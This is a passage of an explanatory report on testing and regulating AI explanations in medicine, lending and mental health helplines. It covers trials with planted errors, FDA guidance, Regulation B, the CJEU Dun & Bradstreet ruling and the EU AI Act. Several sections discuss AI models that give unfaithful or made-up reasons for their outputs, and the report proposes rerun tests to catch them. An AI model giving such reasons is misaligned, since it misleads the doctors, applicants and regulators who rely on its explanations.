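3. **Set the order.** Start with a few cases in which the advice is right, as Dratsch and colleagues did, because doctors who see an early mistake may distrust everything that follows. Put the rest in random order.
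4. **Record what doctors do.** Note the final diagnosis, the doctor's confidence, the time taken and whether the doctor opened the evidence. Have some of the doctors give a first diagnosis before they see the advice, to separate reliance from agreement.
5. **Fix the pass mark in advance.** Decide how much accepted wrong advice is too much, and what gain in accuracy would justify using the model. The researchers in Pakistan entered their plan in a public trial registry under the title *Trust or Verify?*, which makes it harder to change the measure afterwards.

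In a test, only some of the doctors should give a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice, because doing so may change how they use it. Answering first helped people correct a transparent model's mistakes in the apartment experiments, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped doctors more if they saw them before forming a view.

The planted errors make wrong advice more common than it would be in practice, so the hospital has to adjust the results:

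expected accuracy = a × (accuracy when advice is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy when advice is wrong)

where a is the model's accuracy on ordinary cases. In the invented example, the doctor reaches the right diagnosis in 90% of cases with right advice and 42% of those with wrong advice, or 97.5% and 18% with explanations. A trial in which half the advice was wrong would give 66% without explanations and 58% with them, and the hospital might drop the explanations. With a set to 85%, the figures are 83% and 86%. The hospital should report the share of wrong advice that doctors accepted alongside this average, since the average can hide it.

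With 40 doctors in each group, six wrong suggestions per doctor give 240 decisions. These count for less than 240 independent ones, because a trusting doctor tends to accept several. If decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is

240 / (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 160

If doctors accept 30% of wrong advice without explanations and 45% with them, the 95% range for the difference is about 4.5 to 25.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect serious overreliance, but not a difference of a few points. A hospital with fewer doctors could show each doctor every format on different cases, though seeing one format may affect how they respond to the next.

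The trial covers written cases, and behaviour may differ in a busy clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used fixed cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. After launch, the hospital should keep reviewing a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions, as the Kenyan trial did.

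A bank can run the same trial with loan officers and past loans, planting errors such as a quarterly payment of $900 recorded as a monthly one. A helpline whose counsellors approve the model's drafts can plant drafts that miss the danger in a message from someone who has given away a cat and paid all the bills. It can then count how many of those drafts the counsellors send. If the model replies directly, the helpline should plant errors to test its automatic checks and the handover to a counsellor.

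## Checking the system against the rules

A hospital that has tested its doctors and its model together must still check whether it can legally use the model, and on what terms. The rules depend on who is entitled to the explanation. A doctor should have enough information to judge a model's suggestion, a refused applicant has a right to reasons, and a person in distress mostly gets other kinds of protection. None of the rules below requires anyone to explain a model's parameters.

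### What a doctor must be able to review

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency reissued on January 29, explains how it interprets the exception. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

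1. **Inputs it avoids:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. **Inputs it uses:** it displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. **Support:** it gives a professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. **Independent review:** it enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

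Software that fails a criterion is legal, but it counts as a medical device, so the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The guidance is not binding, but a hospital or developer would be unwise to ignore it.

For independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its label provide:

- its purpose, and the professionals and patients it is meant for
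- the information it needs about a patient, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- for each patient, the facts relevant to the recommendation and anything missing or unexpected in the record

These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software" and whether or not it is proprietary, but they don't include publishing the code. The FDA also wants developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the doctor. The law firm Covington describes this emphasis as much stronger than in the previous version, from 2022.

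Two of the FDA's examples show what the independent-review criterion requires. One program lists treatments for kidney failure. It meets the criterion because it names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and points out missing information. The other suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its label gives its purpose and a summary of its performance. It still fails the criterion, and so does not qualify for the exception, because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the record, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

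The FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the independent-review criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. This is one reason a program that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would enforce them if the program predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours. Covington notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

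The FDA's reason is that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently. Cooley, another law firm, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the agency supports this concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The recent trials with ChatGPT are better evidence that doctors follow wrong advice, but they did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

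### Whether a language model can qualify

The FDA says very little about AI in this guidance. It mentions AI techniques as one of several methods that a developer might summarise for doctors, and Covington complains that the guidance does not address medical chatbots for clinicians. But one of its examples is close to the diagnostic suggestion: a program that gives a professional a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this program if it meets the other criteria and the professional makes the final decision.

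A language model could probably fit this description if the hospital kept its task narrow. Suppose a patient has felt tired for three weeks. The model reads the typed notes, suggests an underactive thyroid, and shows the tiredness, a recent weight gain and a blood result beside the guideline passage that lists them. The doctor can use these to judge the suggestion without knowing how the model arrived at it.

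The disclosures about data are harder to provide. The FDA wants doctors to be able to judge whether the data behind a recommendation represent their patients, but a hospital that buys access to a commercial language model may know almost nothing about its training text. The hospital can describe only the cases it used to test the model, and the test results may not hold after the provider updates it. The FDA also treats a program as a device if its diagnosis draws on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. When a model answers from memory, nobody can trace the answer to such a source. Displaying a guideline helps, but it doesn't prove that the model used it.

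Many diagnostic uses fall outside the exception anyway, because it suits cases that can wait and that someone can describe in words. If a patient has collapsed and the model suggests a blood clot in the lung, the decision is too urgent to qualify. If a patient has a slow-growing patch of skin, the doctor has weeks to review the suggestion, but a model that reads a photograph of the patch doesn't qualify either, because it is analysing a medical image.

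In effect, American law lets a developer either make the basis of each recommendation reviewable and stay outside device regulation, or accept FDA oversight, which may include showing that the product works. This is a reasonable compromise between people who want explanations and people who want tested accuracy. However, a program can qualify for the exception without the FDA ever checking its accuracy or whether the basis it displays is the one it actually used.

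### What a refused applicant can demand in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before language models existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

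The official interpretation of Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. This requires the reasons to be faithful, although the regulation doesn't use the word. The requirement is modest, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" would be enough, and the interpretation suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

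The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, once applied these duties explicitly to opaque models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving accurate reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, the bureau warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

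The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day because its new policy was generally not to issue guidance, and that it did not question the content of any of them in its notice. The Act, the regulation and the official interpretation remain in force. A bank with an opaque model must still give accurate reasons, but no current circular explains how that duty applies to its model.

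Even for a simple scorecard, more than one reason can be accurate. The official interpretation accepts several ways to choose the reasons for a low score. A lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the applicant scores 55 (the numbers are invented):

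| Factor | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 10 | 25 | 26 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 22 | 40 |
| Loan size | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| **Total** | **55** | **72** | **94** |

The applicant's main shortfall is 15 points for debt payments when she is compared with people who barely passed, but 20 points for time in her job when she is compared with everyone. Both reasons are faithful to the scorecard, which used both factors, but she can pay off debts much faster than she can build up years in her job. The bank should choose the comparison that helps her decide what to do next, and use it for every applicant.

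A language model that reads her letter has no points to compare. The bank would have to choose its own method for identifying the principal reasons, and the choice matters because different methods gave different results for the hospital sentence in the earlier letter.

### A credit score that contradicted its explanation

The leading European case on explaining automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in 2025. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. CK asked how the company had reached this result. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

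CK's score indicated that her credit was very good. An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the company had not given a proper explanation, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged them, the next court noticed that the company's explanation seemed to contradict the assessment that had led to her being turned down.

That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data about her that was used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, required.

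The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The printout of the bank's 601 parameters would therefore be inadequate in law as well as in practice.

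The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank can work this out for an opaque model by changing the data in her file and running the model again. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

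The CJEU was less helpful on how CK could check whether an explanation was true. The Austrian court had asked whether she must receive enough information to do so. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data under another part of the same article, and that the company had to explain the discrepancy between the two results. It did not adopt the expert's list. In most cases, only a regulator or court with access to the system could check the explanation. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that the Austrian court then had to decide the dispute.

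This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. A bank cannot necessarily avoid it by buying a score and having an employee act on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that automated credit scoring counts as an automated decision. But if a loan officer gives real weight to other evidence, the right may not apply.

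### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act covers some of the decisions that the GDPR right leaves out. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, or because it falls under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them in July. According to Cooley, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I, mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an Annex III system already on the market by the 2027 date will be covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A bank that buys a scoring system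 in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years, unless an update to the underlying language model counts as a substantial modification.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the maker of a system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear, according to RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. These must cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" suggest that a system without this ability is not automatically unlawful. The stated purpose, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, is to address concerns about opaque and complex systems, but the Act does not require such systems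 to be interpretable by design.

A bank that adapts a general chatbot to score applicants may have to write the instructions required by Article 13 as well as follow them, because the Act treats anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as its provider. The bank would struggle to describe a commercial model that it cannot inspect.

Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't limit the share of wrong suggestions they may accept. The hospital's own trial, with planted errors, would show whether its doctors meet the aim of the rule as well as its wording.

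Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This includes decisions that a loan officer makes with a model's help. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. An article published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may be limited, partly for this reason. It also doesn't help most patients. A diagnostic program that is high-risk only as a medical device comes under Annex I, so a patient cannot use Article 86 to ask how it affected the diagnosis.

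It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, applies from the general starting date of August 2, 2026. But the timetable postpones three sections of Chapter III, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant could argue that credit scoring is already on the list in Annex III, and a bank could reply that nothing on that list is legally high-risk until December 2027. The bank would do better to explain its decisions now, since the GDPR may require it to do so anyway.

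### What the law offers a person in distress

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with mental health chatbots by restricting what they may do, and have not required them to explain their replies. Several American states passed such laws in 2025:

| State | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for support tasks, but not to conduct therapeutic communication with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. |
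| Nevada | Companies may not present an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. |
| Utah | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI. Its supplier may not sell users' health information and faces limits on advertising. |
| New York | A companion chatbot must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and must regularly remind them that it is not human. |
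| California | A companion chatbot must have a published procedure for preventing suicide-related content and referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, its operator must report the number of referrals each year. |

A helpline has to check which of these laws covers it. Illinois exempts peer support, so a volunteer service might be able to use a chatbot that a therapist could not. The same law bars licensed professionals from using AI to detect emotions or mental states in therapy. A clinic might violate this rule if it used a model to flag messages from people who may be suicidal, even if a counsellor answered every message. State law in this area is changing quickly, so the helpline should check again shortly before launch.

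Utah's law comes closest to requiring tested performance. A supplier gains a legal defence against some claims if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot, how the supplier responds to signs of danger, and how it tests that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional. This comparison is more useful to someone in distress than an explanation of each reply, but the comparison is hard to make because detecting a difference in rare harms would take a very large trial.

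According to the European Commission, EU rules have required providers since August 2, 2026 to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The person who wrote in then knows that no human is reading, but not whether the advice is safe. A service that uses AI to decide which emergency calls to answer first may also be high-risk under Annex III. In the United States, the FDA's exception for reviewable software covers only advice to professionals, so it does not apply to a helpline that recommends treatment directly to the public. Under its other policies, the FDA may still choose not to regulate a low-risk tool of this kind.

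The focus on warnings and referrals makes sense, because an explanation would help little in the middle of such a conversation. But most of these requirements concern a company's procedures, which can fail. A chatbot might have an approved crisis notice and still not show it to the person who has given away a cat and paid all the bills. California's count of referrals won't reveal this failure, because it includes only the people the system identified.

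### What voluntary standards add

Voluntary standards are more explicit than most laws about whether an explanation must be true. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021:

- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers can understand them.
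- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. A hospital writing a contract can therefore ask a supplier for separate evidence on each NIST principle. Removal tests could measure explanation accuracy, and the share of unanswerable questions on which the model guesses could show how well it recognizes its knowledge limits. But NIST sets no pass mark and does not certify products.

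IEEE 7001, a standard from an international association of engineers, helps organisations specify how much transparency each group needs. It defines separate levels from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level might require only written information about how the system works. At level 3, a user can ask why the system just did something and get a brief answer, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in another situation.

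The bank could aim for level 4 for its applicants, since "what would happen if I paid off my car loan?" is a level 4 question. The helpline might set a low level for the person writing in and a high one for investigators, who need complete records of what the model received and wrote. The standard defines transparency in terms of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, but a feature that answers "why did you do that?" can meet the description of level 3 with a made-up answer, unless the assessor tests it.

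### Where an unfaithful reason would pass

The bank refused the earlier applicant mainly because of her postcode, but its letter cited her debt payments of 45%. The letter breaches Regulation B because it leaves out a principal reason, and it does not meet the CJEU's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied". Yet it looks exactly like a lawful letter. CK's case came to light partly because her good score did not fit with a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a bad score and a plausible story about her debts, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

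A tested explanation can also mislead her. Suppose the bank runs a different model on three versions of her file:

| Debt payments | Postcode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of income | Hers | Refused |
| 35% of income | Hers | Approved |
| 45% of income | A wealthier area | Approved |

The bank can truthfully tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt payments had been 35%. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation, and she can rely on it if nothing else changes. But it leaves out that the bank would have approved the loan with debt payments of 45% if she had lived elsewhere. The CJEU also requires the bank to let her understand which data it used, so she should at least find out that postcode was included. She still wouldn't know that her postcode was enough to change the result unless somebody ran the third version.

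The diagnostic suggestion has a similar weakness. Suppose a colleague has written "looks like another chest infection" in a patient's notes. The model suggests a chest infection, cites the patient's fever and cough, and displays a guideline that mentions both. The displayed information is all true and the doctor can review it independently, so the program appears to satisfy the FDA. But if the remark produced the suggestion, the model has only repeated the colleague's guess, and the doctor may mistake it for a second opinion. The FDA's mammogram example implies that the doctor should know which variables had the most influence, but the guidance does not describe a test that would reveal the omission. The hospital can find the omission by deleting the remark and running the case again.

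| Rule | What the person should receive | How an unfaithful reason could pass |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | A basis that the doctor can review | The cited findings are true and fit the guideline, but something else produced the suggestion |
| Regulation B | The actual principal reasons | The letter names a real weakness in the file, and nobody reruns the model |
| CJEU ruling | The procedure and principles actually applied | The explanation fits the result, so the applicant has no reason to suspect it |
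| Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The loan officer copies the reason the model gave for itself |

Credit laws are therefore stricter than the checks that enforce them. A lender who gives a false reason breaks the rules, but the applicant rarely has the evidence to prove it. The FDA's standard leaves more room for an unfaithful reason because it is meant to support the doctor's own judgement. An unfaithful reason is less of a problem for a doctor, who can examine the patient, than for a credit applicant, but the chest infection example shows that it can still do harm.

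### Whether rules should demand faithfulness or performance

The main argument for demanding faithful reasons comes from the CJEU, which wrote that people cannot fully use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it. An applicant who receives a false reason will dispute the wrong thing. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), likewise states that an explanation is often a precondition for claiming compensation or going to court. Faithful reasons also help regulators find decisions made for unlawful reasons. If a bank's letters must mention postcode whenever it affected the decision, regulators can more easily see a pattern of refusals in poor areas.

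The main practical objection is that researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and a bad measure could reject good explanations. A regulator that tested explanations by removing one reason at a time would have the same problem with redundant evidence as the tests on medical questions. If an applicant breaks three lines of the bank's five-line rule, the bank would still refuse her if she corrected only one, so an accurate letter that lists all three would fail the test.

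Others doubt that explanations are the right remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that people harmed by an automated decision often want action more than an explanation, and that relying on individual rights puts too much of the burden on them. An explanation can also accurately report a bad reason. For example, honestly citing time in a job doesn't make the bank's reason any fairer to a seasonal worker.

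Rules that require tested performance avoid some of these problems. A regulator can compare error rates across groups without waiting for anyone to complain, and a hospital can measure how often its doctors reach the right diagnosis. But the applicant can't tell from a good average whether the bank got her file right. A bank's accuracy figures also leave out mistaken refusals, so a regulator that relied on them might approve a model that wrongly refuses many people.

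Requiring lenders both to measure errors and to test the reasons they give would cost more, and small lenders might respond by buying a system from a large supplier that they understand even less. But much of the work overlaps, because a bank that keeps a working copy of its model can use the same past files for both. A rule could require the bank to rerun a random sample of refusals, first changing the cited factors together, then changing sensitive factors such as postcode while keeping the cited ones the same. Regulators could inspect the results without publishing the model, much as the CJEU lets courts examine trade secrets.

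Such checks need not be large to find common faults. If a share f of refusal letters give a false reason, and a rerun would expose each one, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n letters is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of letters gave false reasons, a sample of 60 would reveal at least one about 95% of the time. If 0.5% did, the chance would fall to about 26%. Real checks would also miss some false reasons, because the person choosing the changes may not think of the factor that mattered. A sample of this size could therefore detect a bank that routinely gives false reasons, but it would not guarantee that any particular applicant received the true reason.

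The balance should differ for the other two decisions. A doctor can often check a suggestion with a scan, so the FDA would protect patients better by asking for evidence of how well doctors perform with the software than by requiring proof that every displayed reason is faithful. At present, companies don't have to give the FDA either for software that qualifies for the exception. For a helpline, a rule on faithful explanations would add very little. Utah's comparison with a licensed therapist is a better starting point, but it would protect people more if the state required it and checked the results, instead of offering a legal defence to companies that choose to file a policy.
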